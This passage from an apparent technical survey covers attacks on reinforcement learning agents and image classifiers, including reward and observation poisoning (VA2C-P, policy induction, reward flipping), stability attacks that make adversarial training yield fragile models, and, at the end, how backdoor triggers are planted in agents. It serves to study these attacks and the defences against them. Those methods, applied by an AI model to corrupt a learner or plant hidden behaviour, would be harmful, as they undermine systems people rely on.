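| 0.4 | 30,000 | 18,000 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 10,000 | 2,000 | No |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The agent doesn't need most of its experiences to be fully clean, since it recovers at an attack rate of 0.4, where only 36 per cent are. At 0.8, a uniformly drawn batch of 32 would contain about six experiences with a clean first observation, but usually only one or two that are clean throughout. The experiments don't show whether the failure at that rate comes from this scarcity, from the poor play that the attack causes, or from both.

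### Exploring the costly mistakes

Behzadan and Hsu also object that ordinary adversarial training perturbs every state with the same probability, although a wrong action costs far more in some states than in others. Their alternative, adversarially guided exploration (AGE), changes the random moves of ε-greedy exploration so that the agent tries bad actions more often. It gives action a in state s the weight

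exp( [ max over a′ of Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ] / T ),

divided by the sum of the weights of all the actions. The temperature T is the exploration rate, which decreases during training.

If left is worth 1.0, right is worth 0.9 and T = 0.1, the formula gives right a probability of 73 per cent, which rises to 99 per cent at T = 0.02. As training goes on, the agent therefore explores less often, but more of its exploratory moves are the mistakes an attacker would want. Because the agent makes these mistakes itself, it can need fewer falsified observations to learn how to recover from them. The formula only partly answers the original objection, because it changes which action the agent explores, not how often it explores in a critical state.

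In experiments on CartPole, training with AGE converged more steadily than training with ε-greedy exploration, and took fewer samples than the agents in the earlier experiment needed under attack. Behzadan and Hsu then trained a DQN adversary against each trained agent, penalizing it for every perturbation. The adversary's strategy converged after about 90,000 training steps against the ε-greedy agent, but had not converged after 100,000 against the AGE agent. It also did less damage to the AGE agent while using more perturbations.

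This is weak evidence of robustness, because an adversary that is still learning may improve. CartPole also has only two actions, so the worst action is the one the agent did not prefer. The ε-greedy agent in that comparison had no adversarial training, so the test doesn't show that AGE protects an agent better than training on attacks does.

### Later evidence on the attack rate

No later study appears to have repeated the DQN experiments with rates between 0.4 and 0.8. The closest is *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, in which Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) perturbed the actions of simulated robots rather than their observations. They trained policies on recorded expert data, then continued training while an attack weakened or strengthened the commands to the joints. The learning algorithm was TD3, which, like DQN, uses a replay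 memory.

On Hopper, with a fixed attack probability of 0.5, the score under attack rose from 13.7 to 83.5, where 100 is expert level. The score without an attack fell from 111.1 to 84.3. Attacks at this probability clearly did not stop the agent from learning. In another test, the probability rose steadily during training to a maximum between 0.1 and 1.0. On all three robots, higher maximums gave better scores under attack and worse scores without one. Ayabe and colleagues attribute the worse scores to attacked experience increasingly dominating the replay memory.

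These agents faced an easier attack than the DQN agents did, because the program computed its perturbations in advance against the original policy and did not adapt them as the agent learned. Lowering the attack probability whenever performance dropped worked even better than increasing it steadily, although a real attacker would have no reason to lower it. After three million steps on Hopper, the performance-based schedule gave 97.5 without an attack and 81.5 under attack, compared with 76.5 and 79.1 for the steady increase.

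Theoretical work on corrupted rewards doesn't point to a limit of one half either. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, proved that an attacker who can alter even a small fraction of the rewards without restriction can cause arbitrarily large errors in ordinary Q-learning. More robust algorithms can reduce this error but not eliminate it. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) constructs two tasks whose true action values differ but whose corrupted rewards look identical, so no learner can tell them apart. The gap between their action values grows with the square root of the corrupted share, and so does the minimum error. Doubling the share raises that minimum by about 41 per cent, with no sudden jump at any share. These proofs cover false rewards, which can do more harm than a slightly altered image, so they don't establish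 a safe rate for attacks on observations.

An attack's severity also depends on more than its rate. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to falsify the observations of a PPO agent controlling the Ant robot. Attacks every 100 steps hurt the agent's performance more than attacks every 500, though even the more frequent attacks affected only 1 per cent of steps. PPO has no long-lived replay memory, so an explanation based on the contents of such a memory can't cover every agent.

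Strong attacks can be useful if they are rare. Schott and colleagues got their best HalfCheetah results by normally capping attack size at 0.3 but occasionally allowing attacks of up to 0.5. However, they warn that attacks that are too strong may trap the agent in one part of the environment.

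## How can an attacker use the learner's own updates to choose what to poison?

An attacker who knows the learning algorithm can predict how a batch of data will change the learner's policy before the learner sees it. The attacker simulates the next update twice, once on the true data and once on a corrupted version, and compares the resulting policies. If they barely differ, the attacker saves its effort for a later batch. VA2C-P, a 2020 attack that works this way, impaired four common learning algorithms more than random corruption did. Other attacks do serious damage without using gradients, and some do so without any knowledge of the learner.

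### The two-level problem

In adversarial training, the developer's training is the outer problem and the simulated attack is the inner one. Poisoning reverses this. The attacker picks a change to the data, the learner updates on the changed data, and the attacker's loss depends on the policy that comes out. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, write the attacker's problem at update k roughly as

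min over Õₖ, …, Õ_K of Σⱼ λⱼ · L(π̃ⱼ₊₁), where π̃ⱼ₊₁ = f(π̃ⱼ, Õⱼ).

Õⱼ is the corrupted version of the data the agent collects before update j, f is the learning algorithm, and the weights λⱼ set how much the attacker cares about each stage of training. The attacker can corrupt at most C of the K updates and change each batch by at most ε. It minimizes a loss L, which is either the policy's expected return or the policy's distance from a target policy that the attacker wants the agent to learn. Minimizing the return is usually harder, because the attacker must find out which behaviour is worst before teaching it to the agent.

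In a recommender system, for example, the attacker could falsify a user's age (an observation), insert a fake recommendation (an action) or hide a click (a reward).

Someone who poisons a classifier can often inspect the whole training set and plan every change before training starts, but an agent's future data don't exist yet and will depend on the policy the poisoning produces. The samples also depend on one another, so a change that looks harmful can backfire. If an attacker lures the agent into an action with a lower immediate reward, that action may lead to a part of the environment where the agent earns far more. Much of the earlier work also assumed that the attacker knows how the environment responds to actions, but the attacker may not.

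The changing data also make attacks harder to detect. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, point out that defences for classifiers rely mainly on detecting shifts in the distribution of the training data. An agent's own exploration constantly shifts its data, so a shift is much weaker evidence of an attack.

### Teaching a DQN to lose

*Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* describes an early attack of this kind. The attacker first trained its own DQN on Pong with the reward reversed, to get a policy for losing. While the learner was training, the attacker altered each new observation so that the losing policy's move would look best, without looking ahead to the learner's update. The learner used the altered observation both to choose its next move and to compute its training target. This attack pushed the learner towards a particular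 policy, whereas the attack in the 2017 recovery experiments only pushed the agent off its preferred action.

This was a black-box attack, so the perturbations came from a replica trained on the same experience. In a separate test, more than 70 per cent of the perturbations made for one DQN also affected a second. Under attack, the target soon scored lower than an unattacked agent and kept losing for the rest of the experiment. According to Behzadan and Munir, it reached a policy that always lost in almost the same number of steps as normal training needs to reach its best performance.

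They did not expect adversarial training to stop such attacks. They thought it would force an attacker to use larger perturbations, but that no developer could find every adversarial example and the retrained network would have new ones. They did not test these claims.

Policy induction relies on the input gradient. Sun and colleagues (not the group behind SHIFT) object that it treats the attacker's desired action like a wrong label in image classification and ignores the action's consequences.

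### Flipping the most sensitive reward

In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018) let the attacker compute the gradient of the training loss with respect to the data. Their agent defends a simulated network of 32 nodes and 48 links against an intruder. It observes which nodes the intruder controls and which links are on, and it can isolate a node, reconnect one, move a critical server or do nothing. When training was not attacked, a DQN variant preserved 21 nodes and an A3C agent preserved 20.

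For each experience in a DQN training batch, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward. It then flips the sign of the reward with the largest gradient if the gradient indicates that the flip would raise the loss. Han and colleagues capped the flips at 5 per cent of all experiences. The attack raised the learner's loss and delayed training, sometimes by a lot, but the agent still learned the best actions.

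A likely reason is that a high loss does not necessarily mean a bad policy. For a squared error, the gradient with respect to the reward is twice the gap between the training target and the current estimate. It shows where the estimate is furthest from the target, but not which actions the learner will choose after the update.

The gradient also poorly predicts the effect of a change as large as a sign flip. Suppose the reward is 1 and the target exceeds the estimate by 0.1, so the loss is 0.01. The gradient is 0.2, which predicts that lowering the reward by 2 will reduce the loss by 0.4. In fact the gap becomes −1.9 and the loss rises to 3.61, yet the attacker's rule would skip this experience.

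Han and colleagues then attacked the states instead of the rewards. In each experience, the attacker reported one healthy node as compromised and one compromised node as healthy, choosing the pair that most reduced the learner's preference for its best next action. The average number of preserved nodes fell from 21 to 3.3 for the DQN variant and from 20 to 4.9 for A3C. When the attacker could falsify only a few fixed nodes, the agents still preserved, on average, fewer than half of the nodes. Attackers who used a substitute model did almost as well as those who could read the real one, and attacking only the first three steps of each episode also worked. The state attack could alter every experience, while the reward attack could alter only one in twenty, so the comparison doesn't prove that false states are more harmful than false rewards.

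Han and colleagues also tried a countermeasure they call adversarial training, although the learner does not train on attacked inputs. Whenever the agent earned a positive reward for an action it had not picked at random, the defender raised that reward by 5 per cent, up to a maximum of 1. They reasoned that when an attack begins, the agent's preferred action is probably still the right one and should be reinforced. This made training much less vulnerable to the more limited state attack. They did not report a test against flipped rewards or against an attacker who knew about the bonus. If an attack had already changed the agent's preference, the bonus would reinforce the wrong action.

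### What one false reward can do

The effect of a false reward depends on the policy that receives it. Take an agent with two actions and no observations. It keeps one number for each action and turns the two into probabilities with a softmax. It learns by policy gradient with a learning rate of 1, using the reward itself in place of the advantage. If it tries an action that it currently picks with probability p and receives a reward r, the update is

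new log-odds = old log-odds + 2(1 − p) · r,

where the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose that the true reward is +1 and the attacker changes it to −1.

| Probability of the action before the update | After the true reward, +1 | After the false reward, −1 | Smallest change in reward that moves the result by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 0.9902 | 0.9898 | 126 |
| 0.01 | 0.068 | 0.0014 | 0.51 |

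At even odds, the false reward reverses the agent's preference. When the agent is already 99 per cent sure, the same falsification changes almost nothing, and the attacker would do better to wait for a sample like the one in the last row, where a confident agent happens to try the action it hardly ever takes. Inflating the reward for that sample can move the policy nearly as easily as at even odds, but such a sample turns up only about once in a hundred steps.

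### VA2C-P: when to attack, and how

The last column of the table is what Sun and colleagues call the stability radius of an update. It is the smallest amount of poison that changes the updated policy by more than δ in at least one state:

φ(δ) = inf { ε : some corruption of size at most ε makes max over s of d( π′(·|s), π̃′(·|s) ) > δ }.

Here π′ is the policy the learner would reach on clean data, π̃′ is the one it reaches on corrupted data, and d measures the distance between two sets of action probabilities. The radius is defined for a single update, so it depends on the algorithm, the current policy and the batch.

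Sun and colleagues prove that poison weaker than the stability radius can lower the return by at most

4δ²γ · Amax / (1 − γ)² + 2δ · Σₛ g(s) · max over a of |A(s, a)|,

where A is the advantage under the clean updated policy, Amax is its largest absolute value, and g(s) is the discounted number of visits to state s. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the limit is at most about six times Amax. This is only an upper limit. A large change of policy makes serious harm possible, but the change could also improve the return, so an attacker needs to control its direction as well as its timing.

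VA2C-P (Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Critic Poison) decides when to attack separately from the direction of the attack. It intercepts each batch after the agent has collected it and before the learner uses it. To decide when to attack, it prepares the most harmful corruption it can find within ε, simulates the update with and without it, and records how far apart the resulting policies are. It attacks if the difference ranks high enough among those recorded so far. With a limit of 100 attacks over 1,000 updates, it starts by attacking roughly the top 10 per cent. If it has used only 20 attacks by the halfway point, it has 80 left for 500 updates and lowers the threshold to the top 16 per cent.

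To decide how to attack, it must predict the return of a policy that nobody has run yet. The learner's own critic is unreliable for this because it has been learning from corrupted data. The attacker sees the true data first, so it trains a separate critic, V, on those. It then estimates how good the poisoned policy would be by averaging

[ π̃′(a|s) / π(a|s) ] · [ G − V(s) ]

over the actions the agent actually took, where G is the discounted return that followed each one. The ratio gives more weight to actions that the poisoned policy would take more often. Subtracting V(s) makes the estimate less noisy when there are few episodes to learn from.

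The attacker uses projected gradient descent to change the data in the direction that most lowers the estimated return of the updated policy. By the chain rule, that direction is the effect of the parameters on the return multiplied by the effect of the data on the parameters, called the update gradient. The update gradient has a simple formula for the most basic policy-gradient method but not for PPO. For PPO, the attacker approximates it by slightly changing one reward, simulating the whole update, and measuring how the parameters change. The attacker repeats this for each reward, so a batch of 80 steps requires 80 simulated updates per gradient.

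Even this attack solves only part of the two-level problem. It minimises the return of the next policy and ignores the effect on later updates, because the data for those updates don't exist yet.

### How much damage VA2C-P did

Sun and colleagues tested VA2C-P against four learners: a basic policy-gradient learner, A2C (a close relative of A3C), ACKTR and PPO. They used the CartPole, LunarLander, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah tasks and averaged the results over ten random seeds. They compared VA2C-P with random poisoning and with a version that chose its corruptions the same way but attacked at random times.

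Both versions lowered the agents' rewards more than random poisoning, which often had little effect and sometimes helped the learner. VA2C-P beat the randomly timed version in almost all cases, so choosing which updates to poison added to the benefit of choosing the right corruption. Attackers who could switch between observations, actions and rewards, targeting the most vulnerable at each update, did significantly better than those restricted to one.

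A black-box attacker trains an imitation of the learner on the same data the learner receives. The attack still worked, though less well than with white-box access, and the attacker had to know which learning algorithm the learner used.

In another test, the attacker tried to make agents in CartPole and LunarLander always go right. VA2C-P succeeded with relatively little attack power, while an FGSM attack modelled on policy induction mostly failed even with much more. A small push past the decision boundary is enough to change a DQN's action, but an agent that samples actions from its policy will still take other actions 49 per cent of the time if FGSM raises the target action's probability to only 0.51.

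The training runs were short, at 1,000 episodes for two of the algorithms and 80,000 steps for the other two. They are good evidence that poisoning can hold a learner back for that long, but weaker evidence on whether it would recover afterwards, as Han and colleagues' agent did from flipped rewards.

### Poisoning without gradients

An attacker can also exploit the learner's current state without computing gradients. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020, a different group from the one that proposed the smoothness penalty) studies Q-learning agents that store their action values in a table. The attacker knows the environment, reads the table at every step and can raise or lower each reward by up to Δ.

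In the main example, the agent moves left or right along a chain of five states, losing 0.1 per move and earning 1 at the goal on the right. The attacker wants it to walk into the wall at the left end. Changing each reward by at most Δ can shift any action value by at most Δ/(1 − γ) in the long run, so it cannot reverse the ranking of two actions whose values differ by more than twice that. With γ = 0.9, the agent is therefore safe in the long run if Δ is below 0.0069. Above 0.132, a fixed table of reward changes is guaranteed to succeed eventually, and in practice attacks also worked at 0.1.

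A fixed table can be very slow because the attacker must wait for random exploration to bring the agent to the right states. An adaptive attacker uses false rewards to steer the agent there. With Δ = 0.2, the fixed attack left the agent disagreeing with the target policy for about 9,430 of 100,000 steps. The adaptive attack with Δ = 1 cut this to about 30. Part of that difference comes from the larger Δ, but when both attacks had Δ = 2, the number of these steps still grew roughly exponentially with the length of the chain under the fixed attack and linearly under the adaptive one. At Δ = 0.1, the adaptive attack had no advantage.

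*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) assumes much less. Its attacker knows neither the learning algorithm nor the environment's dynamics, and it does no learning of its own. It picks an arbitrary policy before training begins, then penalises the agent either for acting like that policy or for acting differently, depending on the version of the attack. A competent learner soon avoids the penalised actions, so the attacker rarely has to intervene again.

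The first version works best when missing one action ruins the agent's chances, as at the only correct turn in a maze. In an open field, the agent could take another route that avoids the forbidden moves, so making it copy a random policy does more harm. Xu and colleagues tested the attacks on six learning algorithms, including PPO and variants of DQN, in eight environments, corrupting between 0.5 and 20 per cent of the training steps. The attacks usually reduced the best performance the agent reached, with a few exceptions such as one DQN variant in LunarLander. Each false reward was large compared with the normal reward for a step, so a developer who checked individual rewards might notice it.

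They also list practical drawbacks of VA2C-P. It takes more computation than the learner itself, requires knowledge of the update rule, and needs a whole batch before it can corrupt any of it, so it can't be used when a learner updates after every step. Xu and colleagues report that their own attack, adapted to VA2C-P's setting, did more damage with less computation. Knowing the learner's updates is therefore useful to an attacker but not essential.

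Some attackers need no access to the data. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023), the attacker controls another agent that the victim trains alongside. Suppose the victim earns 1 for matching its partner's choice of A or B, 0 for a mismatch, and 0.6 for sitting out. The victim learns to play A if its partner always does, but if the partner chooses at random, matching earns only 0.5 on average and the victim learns to sit out. If sitting out earned 0.4 instead, nothing the partner did could teach the victim to sit out. The paper proves that deciding whether such an attack can succeed is NP-hard in general, whereas an attacker who can set the rewards freely can always succeed.

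### Why resisting false observations is not enough

An agent can be perfectly robust to false observations and still be easy to poison. The agent in the softmax example has no observations to falsify, yet a single false reward can reverse its preference. Similarly, VA2C-P poisoned agents so that they learned to go right. A policy that does so whatever it observes would be what the attacker wanted, yet it would pass any test with perturbed observations.

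Sun and colleagues define a separate robustness radius for finished policies as the smallest change to an observation that changes the agent's action. The smoothness penalty and related defences aim to increase this radius by limiting how strongly the policy responds to its inputs. But a false reward changes which action the agent learns to prefer, and the penalty is just as low for a wrong action as for a right one. An attacker who poisons rewards also removes the true rewards that let agents recover in the 2017 experiments.

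This argument rests on definitions and small examples, not measurements. It proves that one kind of robustness does not guarantee the other, but not that adversarially trained deep agents are as easy to poison as ordinary ones. Sun and colleagues tested VA2C-P only against ordinary learners. A smoother network might limit the damage when the attacker falsifies observations during training. It might also spread the damage from a false reward, because a smooth policy has to treat similar states alike, so an error learned in one state would also affect its behaviour in similar ones.

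## Can altered training data make adversarial training produce a fragile model?

Altered training data can make adversarial training produce a fragile image classifier. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) made small changes to training images. Adversarial training on those images produced a classifier that was about a quarter less accurate under attack, though more accurate on ordinary images. No one appears to have published such an experiment on an adversarially trained agent.

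### Strengthening weak features

The attacker changes every training image by at most ε per pixel and leaves the labels correct. The developer then trains adversarially with the same limit, and the classifier faces test-time attacks of that size too. Tao and colleagues call this a stability attack, which, unlike a backdoor, needs no trigger. Their example is an organisation that releases its data for outside assessment but wants to stop competitors from building a robust model with it.

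The changes make each image look slightly more like its own class by strengthening weak features, patterns that are each only faintly predictive of the label. An ordinary classifier combines thousands of these features, and a test-time attacker can reverse them all with a tiny change to the image. Adversarial training normally teaches a classifier to ignore them, but in the altered images they appear reliable enough for the classifier to use.

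Tao and colleagues prove this for a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The features are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. One strong feature has mean y, and d weak features have mean ηy. In this example, η = 0.1, ε = 0.2, d = 300 and σ = 1/3. The training attack shifts every feature by 0.2 against the label. The table gives the mean of each feature when y = +1.

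| Data | Strong feature | Each weak feature |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Clean, after the training attack | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Altered | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Altered, after the training attack | 1.0 | 0.1 |

When the training data is clean, the attack used during training makes each weak feature point to the wrong label, so giving it a positive weight does harm. A negative weight also does harm, because the attack would then raise the feature to 0.3. The best weight is therefore zero, so the classifier learns to use only the strong feature.

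On altered data, each weak feature still points to the right label after the training attack, so the classifier keeps it. The last row of the table is the same as the first because the training attack exactly cancels the attacker's changes. Adversarial training therefore learns what ordinary training would have learned from clean data, which is a fragile classifier that adds 0.1 times each weak feature to the strong one.

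On clean test data, the fragile classifier's total has a mean of 1 + 300 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 4 and a standard deviation of 2/3. The mean is six standard deviations above zero, so the classifier almost never makes a mistake. The robust classifier, which uses only the strong feature, is right 99.87 per cent of the time.

A test-time attack with a budget of 0.2 changes the weak features' contribution from +3 to −3. The fragile classifier's mean drops to −2, three standard deviations below zero. It is then right only 0.13 per cent of the time, and less often if the attacker also lowers the strong feature. The robust classifier is still right 99.2 per cent of the time.

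The developer can detect this failure only by attacking clean data. If the developer tests on held-out altered data instead, an attack of 0.2 merely returns that data to its clean values, and the fragile classifier scores almost 100 per cent.

Shifting the features towards the wrong label does not work against adversarial training in this model. Each weak feature then has a mean of −0.1, but the training attack can move it by 0.2 in the other direction, so a negative weight does not help and the best weight is again zero.

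### Results on photographs

For the experiments on real images, Tao and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 for the altered data and for the attacks in training and testing. They first trained a helper classifier adversarially with a budget of only 2/255, then used its input gradient to change each training image to make it easier for the helper to classify. A slightly robust helper worked better than an ordinary one. They based this choice on the Gaussian model, in which the weak features withstand shifts smaller than 0.1.

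The table compares adversarially trained classifiers, in per cent. The tests under attack used AutoAttack, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the results.

| Image set | Ordinary accuracy, clean training data | Ordinary accuracy, altered training data | AutoAttack, clean training data | AutoAttack, altered training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.17 | 88.07 | 46.99 | 35.44 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.95 | 96.06 | 50.50 | 35.43 |
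| CIFAR-100 | 56.15 | 62.22 | 24.30 | 18.74 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34 | 55.92 | 18.54 | 12.53 |

Ordinary accuracy rose on all four image sets while accuracy under attack fell, so a developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would probably conclude that the altered data was better than the clean data. The rise depends on adversarial training. When Tao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on the same altered images without adversarial training, its accuracy dropped from 94.23 to 75.92 per cent.

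The attacker does not need to know which network design the developer will use. Training on images altered using one design lowered the accuracy of five other designs under PGD attack by 12 to 14 percentage points. Altering all of CIFAR-10 took about 36 minutes.

Four earlier poisons, designed to reduce ordinary accuracy, left the CIFAR-10 classifier with between 44.79 and 47.25 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) also conclude, in their review *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, that the stability attack harms robustness more than the other attacks they compare.

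### When some of the data is clean

These results assume the attacker can alter every training image. Tao and colleagues also left part of CIFAR-10 clean and measured accuracy against 20-step PGD, a somewhat weaker test than AutoAttack.

| Share of images left clean | Trained on the clean images only | Trained on clean and altered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 37.61 |
| 10% | 30.65 | 41.51 |
| 20% | 37.99 | 43.66 |
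| 40% | 44.95 | 46.98 |
| 60% | 47.17 | 49.20 |
| 80% | 49.78 | 50.56 |
| 100% | 50.63 | – |

Leaving a fifth of the images clean removed nearly half of the damage, and leaving four fifths clean removed almost all of it. An attacker therefore needs control over most of the data. In every mixture, a developer who identified the altered images and threw them out would end up with a less robust classifier than one who kept them, because the classifier would have fewer images to learn from.

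### Training with a larger budget

The developer can respond by training against larger attacks. In the Gaussian model, a training budget of ε + η = 0.3 is just enough to bring the altered weak features down to zero, so the classifier gains nothing by using them. With any smaller budget, the classifier keeps them all.

Tao and colleagues also prove that a training budget of 2ε is sufficient for any data and any attacker limited to ε. The altered image lies within ε of the original, and a test-time attack moves the original by at most another ε, so every attacked image is within 2ε of the altered image the classifier trained on. The proof bounds the loss under attack by the worst-case loss in training, so it gives useful protection only if training can make that worst-case loss small.

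On the altered CIFAR-10 images, a training budget of 14/255 worked best, raising accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.44 to 48.63 per cent. This is slightly above the 46.99 per cent of the classifier trained on clean images with 8/255. That comparison could make the defence look more effective than it is, since a larger budget might have helped on clean images too, though probably not by much. In *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) doubled the training budget on clean CIFAR-10 images from 8/255 to 16/255, and accuracy under PGD rose only from 51.71 to 52.54 per cent.

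The larger budget lowers accuracy on ordinary images. With a budget of 14/255, the classifier trained on altered images got 80.00 per cent of ordinary images right, down from 88.07. Using the full 2ε would lower accuracy further. When Wang and colleagues doubled the budget on clean images, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 85.14 to 67.94 per cent. The developer also has to find a suitable budget without knowing how much the attacker has changed, and each attempt takes a full run of adversarial training. Tao and colleagues add that training with large budgets may require much more data.

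Modifying the images during training took less computation but helped less. Gaussian smoothing, the best of the four methods tested, raised accuracy under AutoAttack only to 40.07 per cent.

### Protection for ordinary accuracy

A year earlier, many of the same researchers had recommended adversarial training as a defence against altered training data. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) considered attackers who want the classifier to fail on unaltered test images. People who publish photographs may want this too, so that their pictures are useless to anyone who trains on them without permission.

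Here, adversarial training needs a budget no larger than the attacker's, ε. The original image lies within ε of the altered one, so a classifier that correctly labels every image within ε of the altered image also correctly labels the original. Tao and colleagues tested six poisons on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Ordinary training on the poisoned images gave between 9.40 and 61.35 per cent accuracy, while adversarial training gave between 82.84 and 86.74 per cent. Adversarial training on clean images gave 85.18 per cent. Training with random noise barely helped.

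One of the simplest poisons added the same random pattern to every image of a class. It took about six seconds to make and reduced accuracy under ordinary training to 10.12 per cent, about as good as guessing among ten classes, because the network learned the patterns instead of the objects. Adversarial training restored accuracy to 84.57 per cent.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) got a similar result in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They used PGD to push each training image towards a wrong class but kept its correct label. An ordinary network learned these images almost perfectly but classified only about 6 per cent of the unaltered originals correctly, so the originals were adversarial examples for that network. Adversarial training restored accuracy to 83.01 per cent, while none of the six other defences they tried got above 25 per cent.

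Adversarial training provides this protection but lowers accuracy, even when nobody has altered the data. Fowl and colleagues cite a network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, whose accuracy falls from 76.13 to 47.91 per cent with adversarial training. A developer who is certain that the data is clean and expects no attacks at test time would do better without adversarial training.

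These findings are compatible with the later stability attack because they concern ordinary accuracy, while the attack reduces robustness. One of the six poisons from 2021 also made images easier to classify. Adversarial training on it gave an ordinary accuracy of 86.74 per cent, the highest of the six and above the figure for clean data. At the time this looked like a success for the defence. In the 2022 experiments, ordinary accuracy rose similarly but robustness fell.

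### ADVIN and other poisons that get through

Wang and colleagues designed a poison called ADVIN (adversarially inducing noise). It reduced an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under PGD attack from 51.71 to 0.57 per cent, and its ordinary accuracy from 85.14 to 56.52 per cent.

ADVIN gives every image of one class the features of another. If the attacker adds deer features to every picture of a cat and leaves the label "cat", the classifier learns that deer features mean "cat" and misclassifies real deer. The added features must come from the same class for every image with a given label. The attack failed when Wang and colleagues picked that class at random for each image. They also had to take the features from an adversarially trained network, because adversarial training removes the brittle features that an ordinary network provides.

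The attacker could change each pixel by up to 32/255, four times the developer's training budget. The 2021 proof doesn't cover this case, since it requires the training budget to be at least as large as the attacker's. When Wang and colleagues raised the training budget to 16/255, accuracy under PGD recovered to 44.25 per cent. At 32/255, ADVIN did almost no further harm, but the classifier got only about a third of ordinary images right, whether it trained on altered or clean data.

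Leaving a fifth of the images clean also weakened the attack: accuracy under PGD was 37.92 per cent and ordinary accuracy was 80.57 per cent. Developers may also notice ADVIN during training, because the classifier's accuracy on attacked training images rose above 95 per cent, which is suspiciously high for adversarial training. On clean data, it was about 70 per cent.

Newer poisons reduce ordinary accuracy without a larger budget. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), Zhu, Miao and colleagues compared ten poisons on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 for both the attacker and the developer. Eight left ordinary accuracy between 82.70 and 85.99 per cent, close to the 85.10 per cent with clean data. EntF lowered it to 75.72 per cent, and their own method, MI-UE, lowered it to 70.56 per cent. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) explains that EntF makes images from different classes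 share features.

These results don't contradict the 2021 proof, which shows that the loss on clean images can't exceed the worst-case loss on the altered ones. If a poison makes the classes hard to separate, adversarial training can't reduce the worst-case loss very far, so this limit is too high to be of much use.

An attacker can also alter the data in a way that a per-pixel budget doesn't cover. The One-Pixel Shortcut changes one pixel in each image, making the same change throughout a class. When Hapuarachchi and Xiong adversarially trained a classifier on such images with a budget of 4/255, it reached only 12.20 per cent accuracy, compared with about 85 per cent on clean images. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) still describes adversarial training as a strong, though slow, countermeasure to nearly all poisons of this general type.

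### What might carry over to agents

Agents have no fixed labels, so an attacker would have to work out which action is right in each state, perhaps by training its own agent on the same task. The attacker could then add one faint pattern to the observations when left is the better action and a different one when right is better. The rewards would be genuine, and the learner would probably do well in training because the patterns make the task easier. After deployment, a second attack could reverse the patterns and push the agent towards the wrong actions. This would be the closest equivalent of a stability attack, but it is unknown whether it would work on an agent.

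The smoothness penalty might not prevent this, because it covers only points within ε of the observation the agent receives. If an attacker has already moved that observation by ε, a later attack on the true observation can reach points up to 2ε from the altered one.

The proofs for classifiers do not transfer directly to reinforcement learning because they treat the training set as a sample from a fixed distribution. Tao and colleagues left sequential data for future work, noting that an attacker might exploit the dependence between examples. Without the added patterns, a deployed agent might also choose different actions and reach states that it never saw in training, where a guarantee about the training data does not apply. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), which studies attacks on an agent's learned model of its environment, argues that reinforcement learning's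 reliance on sequential interaction makes poisoning particularly dangerous.

A larger training budget may also be harder to use, since some of the PPO agents that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2020 barely learned to move even at the usual budget. But an attacker who can alter only some of an agent's observations may achieve little, if clean experience helps agents as much as clean images helped classifiers.

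Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, comes closest to the classifier experiments. An attacker could alter every recorded observation before training begins, and if the records come from an expert, the expert's actions could serve as labels. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a lower bound on the reward a policy will earn after an attacker has corrupted part of the records, but this bound does not measure how well the policy would withstand false observations once deployed.

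## Does adversarial training prevent or remove backdoors?

Adversarial training protects image classifiers from some backdoors and makes them more vulnerable to others. The outcome depends largely on whether the attacks used in training can add, erase or distort the trigger, the pattern that sets off the hidden behaviour. No one appears to have published a test of adversarial training against a backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent. Recent attacks on agents use triggers that the usual training attacks would not add, erase or distort, and some insert the backdoor without using the training data.

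### How a backdoor enters an agent

A backdoor attacker wants the agent to take a chosen target action whenever the trigger appears and to play normally the rest of the time. During training, the attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the observations and rewards the target action there. The rest of the training data is unchanged, so the agent also learns its task. The two behaviors don't conflict, because the trigger never occurs in normal play.

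Suppose the left-or-right agent receives a third number, x₃, which is 0 in normal play and 1 when the trigger is present. Poisoned training might produce

Q(left) = x₁ and Q(right) = 0.4·x₁ + x₂ + 2·max(0, x₃ − 0.5).

When x₃ = 0, the agent still goes left at its usual observation. When x₃ = 1, it goes right, because right is worth 1.9 and left is worth 1.0.

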